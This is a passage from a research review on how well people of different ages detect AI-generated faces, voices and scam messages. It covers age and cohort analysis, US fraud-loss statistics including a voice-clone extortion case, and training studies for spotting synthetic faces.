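According to Vanderbilt University's account, neither intelligence nor face recognition predicted success. This is fair for intelligence, which correlated at only 0.08 with scores on the face test. But face recognition correlated at 0.20, almost the same as object recognition. It stopped being a reliable predictor only when the researchers put face and object recognition into one statistical model, and the two abilities overlapped so much (a correlation of 0.81) that their effects are hard to separate. Super-recognisers are also better than other people at detecting AI faces in still images, though *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination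 of AI-generated faces* cites an experiment in which they had no advantage with deepfake videos.

Object recognition also seems to matter with newer fakes. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026), a conference abstract, describes two experiments in which a total of 169 people judged ChatGPT-4o faces and poor-quality webcam photographs. Most participants could see a difference between the two kinds of face but thought the AI faces were real. People with better object recognition were more likely to label the faces correctly, even after Gauthier controlled for age, gender and intelligence. People who see the difference but misread it may need feedback on only a few answers to improve.

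It is unclear whether object recognition explains any of the age gap in the portrait game. Chow and colleagues tested nobody over 45, and within their age range neither object recognition nor success with faces changed reliably with age.

### Reasoning and risk literacy

A scam message gives people more to reason about than a face does. In *Framing digital inauthenticity* (Sarno, Solorio and colleagues, 2026), participants were worse at telling real faces from AI-generated ones than at telling genuine emails and texts from phishing ones.

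Sarno and colleagues report that the ability to recognise fake faces may be related to gender, risk literacy and cognitive reflection. Risk literacy is the ability to understand probabilities and weigh risks. Cognitive reflection is the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind, which researchers usually measure with trick questions. The study also measured digital literacy but does not list it among the related traits.

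Digital literacy looked more useful in Sarno and Allan's *Untangling the Web of Deceit* (2026). A representative sample judged emails, text messages, news headlines, social media accounts and voicemails. People with more digital literacy and more cognitive reflection did better, although Sarno and Allan describe the advantage as modest. People who struggled with one kind of deception tended to struggle with the others.

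One explanation is that digital literacy consists largely of knowing what to check. A reader who knows how web addresses work can catch a fake bank email, but that knowledge doesn't help them spot an AI-generated portrait. If this explanation is right, a course in online safety could protect people from phishing without making them any better at recognising deepfakes.

### Learning whom to trust

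Detecting deception may also depend on how well people learn from being let down. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from several decks and learn by trial and error which decks lose money in the long run. A social version pairs each deck with a face. The trustworthy-looking faces go with the winning decks for some players and with the losing decks for others.

*Age-group differences in trust-related decision-making and learning* compared 143 younger and 129 older adults on the original and social versions. Both groups at first favoured the trustworthy-looking faces. As the game went on, older adults did worse than younger adults on every version, especially when a trustworthy-looking face went with a losing deck.

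Frei, Lighthall and colleagues (*The Social Iowa Gambling Task*, 2026) had about 150 younger and older adults play a social version of the Iowa Gambling Task. Those who played better were also better at recognising lies in videos and telling AI-generated faces from photographs. The relationship was similar in both age groups, so the game might help identify vulnerable people of any age.

Older people's lower scores on the game could also explain part of the age gap in detecting fake faces. Showing this would require another mediation analysis, which would have the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. The two skills might decline together only because each depends on memory or attention.

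Another possible influence is interoception, the ability to sense signals from one's own body, such as a heartbeat. In *Interoceptive accuracy enhances deception detection in older adults*, older people who were better at this were also better at detecting liars and phishing emails. There was no such relationship among younger people.

### Are people who detect fake faces also good with voices?

Ivory and colleagues found little sign that people who are better at detecting AI-generated faces are also better at detecting AI-generated voices. Their young participants had an average d′ of 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. The correlation between scores on the two tasks was roughly 0.15 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Face scores accounted for only about 2% of the differences in voice scores.

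Ivory and colleagues argue that such a weak relationship would have little practical importance even if a larger experiment confirmed it. This is doubtful because the voice task was so hard. With 40 clips per person, luck alone would give d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual figure was 0.45. Luck therefore probably explains most of the differences between listeners, and a face test can't predict luck. A rough correction for luck in both tasks raises the correlation to between 0.3 and 0.4.

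People who were confident about faces also tended to be confident about voices (a correlation of about 0.8), and this link was much stronger than the one between their skill at the two tasks. They were somewhat more confident when they judged faces correctly, but their confidence about voices was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

The useful clues may also differ between faces and voices. Participants who relied more on the smoothness of the skin were more accurate with faces. Those who listened for breathing did slightly better with voices. This is odd because the clips came from Lavan and colleagues, who had removed the breaths. Ivory and colleagues tested eight clues for each task, so the breathing result could easily be chance.

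A general "AI literacy" score is therefore hard to interpret. A score from self-ratings might mostly measure confidence, and one from a face test would be weak evidence that someone could recognise a cloned voice on the phone. Sarno and Allan found a weakness shared across five kinds of deception, but listeners could judge even the voicemails by their wording. A longer and easier voice test, with older participants, would better show how much the skills of spotting fake faces and cloned voices overlap.

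### Trust in people who plead for help

When a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble, the victim has to decide whether a plea for help is honest. Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, studied a similar decision without AI. They showed 119 younger and older adults real footage of people pleading for help finding a missing relative. Some of the speakers were honest, and others were later convicted over the relative's disappearance or death.

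Older adults were about as good as younger ones at telling liars from honest speakers (d′ of 0.60 against 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance). But they had a stronger truth bias (criterion of 0.44 against 0.12). At those averages, older adults would catch about 44% of the liars and wrongly doubt about 23% of the honest speakers, compared with about 53% and 37% for younger adults.

Gunderson and ten Brinke also found that people with a stronger truth bias donated more to the liars. According to Hughes, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable brain activity for high-stakes deception detection in young and older adults*, this relationship was stronger among older adults, but the donations were hypothetical. People might have been more careful with real money. Trusting people may also have offered more to the honest speakers, which would be a benefit of the bias.

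Hughes and colleagues did not find the same age difference when they showed 20-second pleas to 53 people aged 18 to 33 and 50 people aged 55 to 78 in a brain scanner. They report a criterion close to 0 in both groups. However, both groups caught about 30% of the liars and believed just over half of the honest speakers, which would give a criterion of about 0.3 in each group. Questions that participants left unanswered might explain the mismatch, but on either set of figures the older group was no more trusting than the younger one.

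The shorter clips or the distractions of the scanner may have changed how people responded, or the first result may have been specific to the people who took part. Greater trust in old age does not appear in every task, as the ratings of photographs in Washburn and colleagues' experiment showed.

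## Is the gap due to ageing or to generation?

Nobody yet knows how much of the gap between younger and older adults comes from ageing and how much from generation, because the experiments compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew older. Ageing probably plays some part, and the evidence for this is clearer for voices than for pictures. Growing up with digital technology doesn't seem to be enough to make someone good at recognising fakes, because children and teenagers have usually done about as well as adults, or worse.

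### Why a single survey can't separate them

An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, whatever a person's year of birth. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, for example because some of them used the internet as children. A period effect changes everyone's results at a given date, and could be caused by better generators or wider public suspicion.

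A person's age equals the year of measurement minus the year of birth, so in any one survey the older people were also born earlier. Bell (2020) points out in *Age Period Cohort analysis* that researchers can't change one of these three values while holding the other two constant.

In the portrait game, Kim and colleagues found an accuracy of 80.5% for people in their forties and 65.9% for people in their sixties. If the two groups were 45 and 65 years old on average, accuracy was 0.73 percentage points lower for each extra year of age. Suppose that accuracy changes by A points with each year that a person ages, and by C points with each later year of birth. Someone who is a year older in the same survey was also born a year earlier, so the survey measures the difference between the two:

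A − C = −0.73

The gap could be due entirely to ageing (A = −0.73, C = 0), entirely to generation (A = 0, C = 0.73), or to a mix of both (for example, A = −0.40, C = 0.33). All three fit equally well.

### Ways round the problem

Researchers can also test the same people again, or test new people of the same age in a later year. Both designs measure a difference that includes the period effect, P, which is the change in accuracy with each calendar year.

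| Design | What it measures per year | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| One survey of people of different ages | A − C | Ageing and generation |
| The same people tested again later | A + P | Ageing and period |
| New people of the same age tested later | P + C | Period and generation |

The three measurements cannot determine A, P and C separately, because the third is always the second minus the first: (A + P) − (A − C) = P + C. Even with perfect data from all three designs, infinitely many combinations of A, P and C would fit equally well. Bell calls these combinations the "line of solutions".

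The designs also have practical weaknesses. When researchers follow people for 20 years, those in poor health are more likely to drop out, which can hide a decline, and those who stay get practice at the test. Repeated surveys need a similar mix of people each time, and researchers must choose between reusing old fakes, which would test an outdated skill, and using new ones, which would add a period effect.

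Researchers can get a single answer only by adding an assumption. The simplest is that one of the three effects (age, period or cohort) is zero. In a study of mental health, Bell assumed no steady trend from one calendar year to the next. Under that assumption, mental health declined throughout life, whereas without it, mental health seemed to worsen until midlife and then improve. Assuming no period effect would be hard to defend for synthetic media, since the fakes keep changing.

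A weaker assumption is that ageing never improves detection and that people born later are never worse at it. Ageing would then account for anything from none to all of the 0.73 points. But people born later may in fact be worse at detection. If accuracy were 0.1 points lower with each later year of birth, ageing would have to lower it by 0.83 points a year to produce the same gap.

Researchers can also replace year of birth with something it stands for, such as experience with digital images. People born in the same year differ in experience, so its effect can be estimated separately from that of age. Bell warns that this works only if the replacement accounts for the whole effect of age, period or generation.

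Bell argues that the statistical methods that appear to separate all three effects without any assumption each contain a hidden one, and that a different assumption can fit the data equally well but produce a very different answer. Grouping people by birth year can also introduce a hidden assumption. For example, an analysis that compares "digital natives" with everyone else may assume that year of birth makes no difference within either group. The start and end years of generations such as Millennials often have little justification.

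A sudden change in accuracy with age is easier to attribute to ageing or generation than a steady one. In the portrait game, accuracy was nearly level through the twenties and thirties and lower from the forties onwards. This drop fits either explanation, because people who were 40 in 2025 were about ten when home internet access began to spread, and were also near the age at which many people first need reading glasses. If the game were repeated in 2035, a drop that still began at about 40 would suggest ageing, while one that began at about 50 would be better explained by generation.

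### A forecast for people in their forties

Suppose researchers run the portrait game again in 2045, with equally difficult pictures and similar volunteers. People who were 45 in 2025 will then be 65. If the gap is due entirely to generation, they will still score about 80%. If it is due entirely to ageing, their score will fall to about 66%, the same as people in their sixties in 2025.

| Cause of the gap | Aged 45 in 2045 | Aged 65 in 2045 | Aged 65 in 2045, harder fakes |
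|---|---|---|---|
| All generation | 88.5% | 80.5% | 56% |
| Half generation, half ageing | 84.5% | 73.2% | 54% |
| All ageing | 80.5% | 65.9% | 53% |

Even if the gap is due entirely to generation, 65-year-olds will still score 8 points lower than 45-year-olds in 2045. These two groups were 45 and 25 in 2025, and the older group already scored lower then.

The last column shows how better generators could change these forecasts. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that adults in the United States identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Their advantage over guessing fell from 21 points to 4, about a fifth of its earlier size. If it shrank by the same proportion again, the two forecasts for people now in their forties would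 be 56% and 53% at age 65, a difference of about 3 points instead of 14.6.

This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows how quickly fakes will become harder to detect. The portraits in the game also came from 2025 systems, yet people recognised most of them as fake, so the choice of pictures can matter as much as how new the generator is.

Better fakes could also mislead researchers who follow the same people over time. If they used up-to-date fakes each time, accuracy could fall from 80.5% to 56% even if ageing had no effect. Comparing the older people with a new group of 25-year-olds would show whether everyone had got worse, but the two groups would again belong to different generations.

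### Evidence for ageing

The best evidence for ageing as a cause comes from voices. In Herrmann and Cui's experiment, skill at recognising emotion in speech accounted for part of the age gap, but experience with voice assistants did not, as one would expect if older people process speech less well. However, the emotion test also compared people of different ages at one point in time, so the difference in that skill could be partly generational.

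For pictures, the main argument is that most of the age gap remained after Kim and Kim adjusted for self-rated confidence, exposure to AI and attitude towards it. Among phone users, age and sex accounted for 26% of the variation in accuracy. The three self-ratings accounted for another 9%, and the clues people reported using added only 1%.

The remaining gap isn't necessarily all due to ageing. A single question about exposure to AI doesn't measure how much people have edited photographs, played video games or browsed social media over their lives. These habits differ between generations, and some may help people notice an AI-generated image.

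Older people were also slightly worse at detecting the hand-edited photographs that Nightingale and colleagues used, so unfamiliarity with AI-generated pictures can't be the only reason for age gaps. A cohort effect is still possible, because younger people may have had more practice with editing software.

Brain scans add little to the case for ageing. Washburn and colleagues found that the link between brain activity and perceived realness did not differ between the age groups, although University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) could give the impression that lower activity in the anterior insula explains the age gap. This lower activity may help to explain why people of any age find deepfake faces convincing.

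### Evidence for generation and for the date of the test

In the portrait game, accuracy fell with age more than twice as fast on phones as on computers. Generation could explain this if the older people who chose a computer had spent more of their lives using one. But ageing could equally explain it, because small screens are harder to see with older eyes. Kim and Kim did not measure eyesight, screen size or lighting, so the difference between devices can't show whether the cause is ageing or generation.

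Older phone users had less exposure to AI, which may well be a generational difference, but this explained only a small part of the gap. Their lower confidence explained more, though they may have been less confident simply because they found the task harder.

Differences between people only about ten years apart are better evidence for a generational effect, because ageing should matter little over so short a time. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* compared Millennials aged 29 to 39 with people aged 17 to 28. The Millennials rated a customer service chatbot as more human-looking, empathetic and trustworthy than the younger group did. However, rating a chatbot is different from deciding whether something is fake. In the portrait game, people in their twenties and thirties scored almost the same.

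The listening game provides a clue about period effects. Accuracy fell with age in 2021, but Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend among players aged 18 to 49 in 2026. Neither ageing nor generation is likely to have changed the pattern so quickly. Ageing should affect accuracy in much the same way in both years, and only about five of the 32 ages in that range would be filled by people who were too young to be included in 2021. New recordings or a different mix of players are more likely explanations.

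The players' greater suspicion in 2026 could also be a period effect, or only a response to harder fakes. The game was anonymous, so Müller and Choong could not compare the answers of people who had played in both rounds.

### Are "digital natives" better at it?

A digital native is someone who grew up with computers and the internet. If growing up this way teaches people to recognise synthetic media, today's children and teenagers should have an advantage, and those who use technology most should do best.

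Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested 37 children aged 6 to 10. The children learned about a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures, watched it do so, and had four practice rounds. They then judged whether the SmartBot or a human teacher had produced each of 128 short texts and pictures of objects, art and faces. The researchers told them that the SmartBot and the teacher had each produced exactly half.

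The children got 49% right, compared with 59% for 49 adults aged 18 to 34. The children did best with objects (54%) and worst with faces (43%). A score reliably below 50% means they noticed some difference but misread it. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2. Adults in the brain scanner also rated faces from this system as more real than photographs.

The children's lower accuracy doesn't by itself disprove the claim about digital natives, because they are younger as well as born later, and a seven-year-old still has a lot to learn. A comparison among the children is more useful, since they were all close in age. Those who used technology more at home were less accurate (a correlation of −0.52, with a 95% interval of −0.73 to −0.24). Age, vocabulary and reasoning did not reliably predict accuracy.

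Langer and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have come to see AI-generated material as normal. Another explanation they offer is that these children were used to newer, more polished AI pictures and so mistook the flawed ones in the test for human work. If so, heavy users might do better with newer fakes. The sample was small and mostly well-off, and parents reported how often a child used each device, including the television, but not what the child did with it. Chein's team found a similar pattern among adults judging AI-written posts.

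*Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (2026) compares how well older adults and children tell AI-generated images from real ones. This comparison can help decide which group needs more help, but it can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. If the older adults do worse, the cause could be their age or their generation. If the children do worse, they may be too young, and could overtake today's older adults once they grow up.

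Teenagers don't have a clear advantage either. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), 33 high-school art students judged six human-made and six AI-generated artworks and were right 59.8% of the time. They labelled half of the AI-generated works as AI-generated, but only about 30% of the human-made ones. They therefore had some ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity d′ of about 0.5) and leaned towards "human-made" (criterion c of about 0.26), although Razak treats their 50% accuracy on the AI-generated works as equivalent to guessing. Doss and colleagues' middle-school pupils were on average about as accurate on videos as adults 40 years older, though they were more inclined to call a clip fake.

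Young people can improve with the right kind of experience. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students tried to identify AI agents imitating them in a live group activity. The students became more accurate over time, even as the agents' style and content grew closer to their own. They relied less on wording and more on the social situation, the context and whether the other party seemed to have a body. This suggests that what people do with technology matters more than how early they start.

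### Who takes part

Studying volunteers can make an age gap look larger or smaller than it is. In the portrait data, 79 of the 1,667 people (5%) were in their sixties and 46% were in their twenties. In the large online test from which Nightingale and colleagues drew their participants, people aged 60 to 75 made up about 6%. These older age groups make up a far larger share of adults in most rich countries.

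Older people who join such experiments are probably healthier, better educated and online more often than most people their age. For example, the older group in Washburn and colleagues' study had more education than the younger one, although older generations generally spent less time in school.

The way researchers recruit participants can hide part of the gap, whether it comes from ageing or from generation. Researchers who exclude people with cognitive impairment or hearing aids remove some of the changes that come with ageing. Those who recruit through social media miss many older people with little digital experience, which hides part of any cohort effect. In both cases, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. If the portrait game's players in their sixties represented only half of their age group, and the other half would have guessed and scored 50%, the true average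 would be about 58% rather than 65.9%.

Younger players also volunteer, and people who enjoy a detection game may be better at it than others their age. Müller and Choong also could not control what equipment people listened on. Nationally representative panels, like those Doss and colleagues used, reduce self-selection, though some people still decline to take part.

Changes in who volunteers could be mistaken for a cohort effect. A 65-year-old who joined a web game in 2025 may have been unusually comfortable with technology. By 2045, most people of that age will have used the internet for decades, so the volunteers may be more typical. They could then score lower on average than the 2025 volunteers, even if 65-year-olds as a whole had become better at recognising fakes.

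## Who loses money to voice-clone scams and other AI fraud?

In US fraud records for 2025, people aged 60 and over lost about four times as much per AI-related complaint as everyone else but filed only about one in seven of the complaints. Most of the reported money went to fake investments, and calls from supposed relatives in distress accounted for very little of it. The age difference in losses seems to come mainly from how much money people have, although older people also lose money more often to some kinds of scam.

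### A call that lasted five and a half hours

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a number she didn't know. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard what she took to be her daughter's voice, crying and saying sorry. She described the call in *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), her written testimony for a US Senate hearing in July.

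The man came back on the line, told Del Mastro that her daughter had seen a drug deal, and demanded $20,000. He threatened to kill or sell her daughter. He told Del Mastro to keep her phone charged, because if they lost touch she would never see her daughter again. She left the house with the line still open, mouthing to her husband that someone had kidnapped their daughter. When she went into a shop to send money, she had to stay silent and leave the phone on so the man could listen.

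Her husband later joined her, and between them they made four payments to Mexico. About four hours into the call, Del Mastro heard the daughter's voice again, saying she was sorry and loved her. A second, harsher man then threatened the family until the couple sent a last $1,200. When the caller said he had released the daughter, Del Mastro rang her and found that she was at work.

In Del Mastro's account, the daughter's voice spoke only twice, briefly each time. A clone therefore had to be convincing for only a few seconds, and the scammers otherwise relied on threats. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study did worse with short clips, and the sobbing may have hidden any flaws in the voice. The scammers' order to stay on the line kept Del Mastro from making a call that would have ended the scam.

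The caller may not have used AI. Leib (2026), *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, describes the use of AI as suspected, and the police were still investigating. A terrified parent might also mistake an accomplice's sobbing for a daughter's. The witness list for the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) nevertheless describes Del Mastro as the victim of an "AI-enabled scam". Most victims can't check whether AI was used, which makes these crimes hard to count.

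### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of complaints that mention AI, with separate figures for people aged 60 and over.

| Complainants | Complaints that mention AI | Reported losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 and over | 3,143 (14%) | $352 million (39%) | about $112,000 |
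| Everyone else | 19,221 (86%) | $541 million (61%) | about $28,000 |
| Total | 22,364 | $893 million | about $40,000 |

"Everyone else" includes people who didn't give their age. About 22% of all complaints to the centre lacked an age. If the same was true of AI complaints, people aged 60 and over filed about 18% of the AI complaints that gave one.

These figures show little sign that AI has shifted the burden of fraud towards older people. Older people filed 20% of all complaints to the centre in 2025 and reported 37% of all losses. In cases involving AI, their share of losses was about the same and their share of complaints was smaller. Scammers may use AI less often on older people, or older people may be less likely to notice or mention that AI was used.

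The mean of $112,000 is a poor guide to what a typical older victim loses, because a few very large losses can pull it up. The FBI gives no median for AI complaints, but in other fraud data the mean can be many times the median. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, received 109,580 reports of lost money from people aged 60 and over in 2024. The FTC (2025) puts their losses at nearly $2.4 billion, or about $22,000 per report, with a median of $900.

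### How much of the money went to fake relatives?

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI losses, with an average loss of about $145,000 per complaint. The FBI says scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos in which a celebrity or company boss appears to recommend an investment.

Investment fraud's true share of the losses may be higher, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the losses. If the remaining $95 million also came from investment fraud, its share would be 81%.

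The FBI separately reports losses of just over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI total, to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a loved one in trouble. It is unclear whether this figure covers every distress scam or only complaints that mention AI, so losses to cloned voices could be lower. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams of every kind in 2025 (FTC, 2026).

A small total can still represent many victims. Del Mastro and her husband lost $5,400, and it would take more than 900 losses of that size to reach $5 million. The figures also leave out the hours of terror and the people who got a similar call but didn't pay.

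The FBI says that scammers also use cloned voices to ask companies for payments and to promote fake investments, but it doesn't say how much of the money lost in these ways involved a cloned voice. The $5 million therefore covers only scams that impersonate relatives, and the total lost to all voice cloning is unknown.

### What the figures miss

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains a reference to AI. A victim who never suspects a cloned voice is unlikely to mention one, so the FBI's count misses the most convincing fakes. If older people are worse at recognising synthetic voices, the count may miss more of their cases than younger people's.

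The label can also cause AI fraud to be overcounted. Del Mastro's case would qualify if she mentioned AI, even if the voice belonged to an accomplice. So would a complaint about a fake investment that promised profits from AI trading software, even if the scammer used no AI. The FBI doesn't say how many complaints are like this.

Investment scams of all kinds cost people more than $8 billion in 2025, and the FBI argues that this shows many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. Some victims surely fail to notice AI, but the figures don't show that many do, because many of the other scams may not have used it. AI fraud is also a new category, so there are no earlier figures to show whether it is growing.

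Many victims don't report a fraud to anyone official. To allow for this, the FTC used a study that matched customer records from nine fraud cases with complaints. About 2.0% of victims complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% did so in cases with a higher average. The FTC divided the losses reported in 2024 by these rates:

$154 million ÷ 0.020 ≈ $7.7 billion (losses under $1,000)

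$12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $188 billion (losses of $1,000 or more)

This gives a total of about $196 billion for all ages, of which the FTC attributes $81.5 billion to older adults. The FTC also made a lower estimate of $31.3 billion, including $10.1 billion for older adults, by assuming that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it.

Little evidence supports either assumption. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives an even wider range for older adults in 2025, from about $13 billion to $119.5 billion.

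The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that AI fraud actually cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the reported losses. Using much the same multiple for both assumes that victims of AI fraud are as likely to report it as victims of other online crime, which nobody has shown.

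In *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (Winters, 2026), the federation's director of AI and privacy said that true losses to online scams are 7 to 25 times reported losses. Even if distress scams cost 25 times the reported amount, the total would have been $125 million, about a seventh of reported AI-related losses.

Surveys by security companies need at least as much caution. Most respondents can't know whether they have received a call from a cloned voice. The companies also sell protection against such calls, which gives them a reason to publicise high numbers.

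### Losing money less often, but losing more

FTC reports cover all kinds of fraud and allow a fuller comparison by age. In 2024, after adjusting for the size of each age group, people aged 60 and over were less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money, but more likely to report a fraud that had cost them nothing. About 74% of the older group's reports mentioned no loss.

When older people lost money, they usually lost more than younger adults. The median loss was $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those 80 and over. Adjusted for population, people aged 60 and over were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report losing more than $100,000.

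The pattern was similar in Illinois in 2025. *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* (Shimpi) used FTC data to show that 41.5% of people aged 19 and under who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with 16.0% of those aged 80 and over. But the median loss was $129 in the youngest group and $1,500 in the oldest. A federal consumer agency's report, summarised by Orrick (2026), also found that people in their twenties lose money to fraud more often than people in their seventies, but in smaller amounts.

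The FTC says older people may be better at resisting scams, or may be more willing to report attempts that failed. A retired person who reports every fake call from a bank will have a low rate of loss per report, even if some scams succeed.

Who files the report may also affect the median loss. In 2024, someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with 2% to 4% for people under 60. Such reports involved larger losses at every age, perhaps because relatives step in only when a lot of money has gone. This probably makes the typical loss among the oldest people look somewhat larger than it is.

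People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in the FTC's data for 2025, but $7.7 billion in the FBI's. The FTC left the FBI's complaints out of its age comparisons for 2024 because the two agencies use different age brackets.

### Targeted, deceived or with more to lose?

A group can lose more money because scammers approach it more often, because more of its members believe the scam, or because each victim has more to lose. As a rough formula:

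average loss per person = chance of being targeted × chance of being deceived into paying × amount paid

The laboratory experiments on detection are relevant only to the second of these. If older people had lost the same average amount per AI complaint as everyone else, they would have lost about $88 million instead of $352 million. The other $264 million comes from their larger losses per complaint.

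The FBI breaks down complaints about online crime in general by both age and type of crime, but it doesn't do this for AI complaints. In the general figures, the average loss per complaint follows two very different patterns.

| Age | Investment fraud: complaints | Investment fraud: mean loss | Tech-support fraud: complaints | Tech-support fraud: mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 6,102 | $26,700 | 3,045 | $15,000 |
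| 30–39 | 10,996 | $51,400 | 4,864 | $24,500 |
| 40–49 | 13,737 | $83,900 | 5,182 | $50,400 |
| 50–59 | 12,773 | $136,900 | 5,512 | $51,400 |
| 60 and over | 16,926 | $207,900 | 21,333 | $48,800 |

The mean loss to investment fraud rises with every decade of age. It almost doubles between people's twenties and thirties, although those two age groups were about equally good at spotting fakes in the portrait game. A decline in that ability is therefore unlikely to explain this part of the rise. Savings are a simpler explanation, since people usually have more in their thirties than in their twenties, and more still in their fifties.

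Older people also don't seem to fall for investment fraud more often. About twice as many Americans are over 60 as are in their fifties, but the older group filed only about a third more complaints. The FTC found that older adults were much less likely than younger ones to report losing money to investment fraud. Investment fraud accounts for most AI fraud losses, so having more money to lose is probably the main reason older people's losses are so large.

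In tech-support fraud, a scammer pretends to fix a computer or protect an account. The mean loss hardly changes after age 40, but people aged 60 and over filed almost four times as many complaints as people in their fifties. The FTC found that older adults were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to this fraud. The age difference must come mostly from how often scammers target older people or how often they succeed in deceiving them. Complaint data can't separate the two, because they don't include the number of people the scammers approached.

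The FBI groups romance scams and distress calls into one category, in which both the number of complaints and the mean loss rise with age. People aged 60 and over filed 10,188 complaints, with a mean loss of about $57,300, while people in their fifties filed 3,745, with a mean loss of about $35,100. Per person, the older group filed about a third more complaints. Distress calls are only a small part of this category, so the pattern may not apply to them.

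The distribution of wealth also fits the first explanation. Novak (2026) reports in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that people aged 62 to 80 hold about 51% of US wealth. Among FBI complainants who gave their age, those aged 60 and over reported 46% of the losses. Relative to their wealth, older Americans don't lose an unusually large amount. This comparison is rough, because much of their wealth is in houses and pensions that a scammer can't quickly reach.

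A large loss can reflect deeper deception as well as greater wealth, because someone who believes a scam for longer may make more payments. Del Mastro and her husband paid four times because they kept believing the caller, but the money they had limited the total. He had asked for $20,000 and got $5,400. Before the last payment he demanded another $2,000 and settled for the $1,200 they had left. A couple with more savings could have been equally deceived and lost several times as much.

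All these figures come from the United States. The age difference in losses could be smaller in countries where older people hold less of the wealth or where banks stop suspicious payments faster.

The FBI doesn't give victims' ages for calls from fake relatives, so these cases can't yet be split by age. Older people may well be more likely targets, because a scammer who poses as a child or grandchild needs a victim who has one. They may not be much easier to deceive, since age made no reliable difference when Barrington and colleagues tested people on voice clones, though few of the listeners were old. Leib reports that Del Mastro, a Navy veteran, told the television programme *Good Morning America* that she is usually very good in a crisis, but she "totally, totally believed" the caller.

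## Can people be trained to detect synthetic media?

Short lessons can make people better at recognising AI-generated faces and pictures, and in one set of experiments the benefit lasted at least 20 days. But some of the reported gains come only from greater suspicion, because people who answer "fake" more often will catch more fakes even if they are no better at telling fake from real. Brief lessons on voices and scam emails have mostly just made people more suspicious. Very little of this research has included people over 65.

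### Correcting a wrong impression of AI faces

Training has shown the most promising results with faces that untrained people judge less accurately than they would by guessing. Researchers at the University of Southampton developed a lesson called DISCERN-AI for faces generated by StyleGAN2, the system used in the brain-scanner experiment. According to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the lesson takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts.

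The first part of the training covers clues that people interpret the wrong way round. A well-proportioned, familiar-looking face seems human but is more likely to be AI-generated, while a memorable face is more likely to be real. The second part covers clues that people overlook, such as a very polished image, which suggests AI. The third covers features to ignore, such as smooth skin and smiling. According to the University of Southampton's project overview, learners practise on a mix of real and AI faces, guessing each time before seeing the answer.

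*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments, with 661 people in total, on a lesson in telling real faces from AI-generated ones. People did worse than chance without the lesson and better than chance with it. In the two experiments that retested people after 20 days, they still did better than chance. The university reports that trained people caught more fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement. Computer models trained on the clues taught in the lesson did better, with 94% accuracy, so trainees weren't making full use of those clues.

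Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, gave trainees even less instruction, directing 45 people's attention to general impressions of each face without explaining how to use them. University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* lists six impressions: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 improved on faces they hadn't trained with, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. Their confidence became a useful guide to their accuracy only after training. A separate group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. An online version of the training also worked.

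Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so people whose score nearly doubled must have started at about 50% or lower. If the score counts real and AI faces equally, they must have improved mostly by getting better at telling the two apart (higher sensitivity, or d′), because someone who can't do that stays at 50% however suspicious they become. If the score counts only AI faces, greater suspicion could explain part of the gain.

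The low starting point may help explain why these lessons work so well. Someone who gets only 30% right could get 70% by reversing every answer, without noticing anything new in the images. Reversing answers wouldn't help with pictures or voices that people can't tell apart at all.

### Lessons about visible flaws

Most other lessons teach people to look for mistakes, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that joins the face oddly. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes a five-minute lesson of this kind for StyleGAN3 faces, which included flawed examples and ten practice faces with feedback. Ordinary participants who took the lesson performed only at about chance (average d′ of −0.07), while a separate group who didn't take it performed worse than chance (−0.49). Super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.74 with the lesson and 0.02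 without it.

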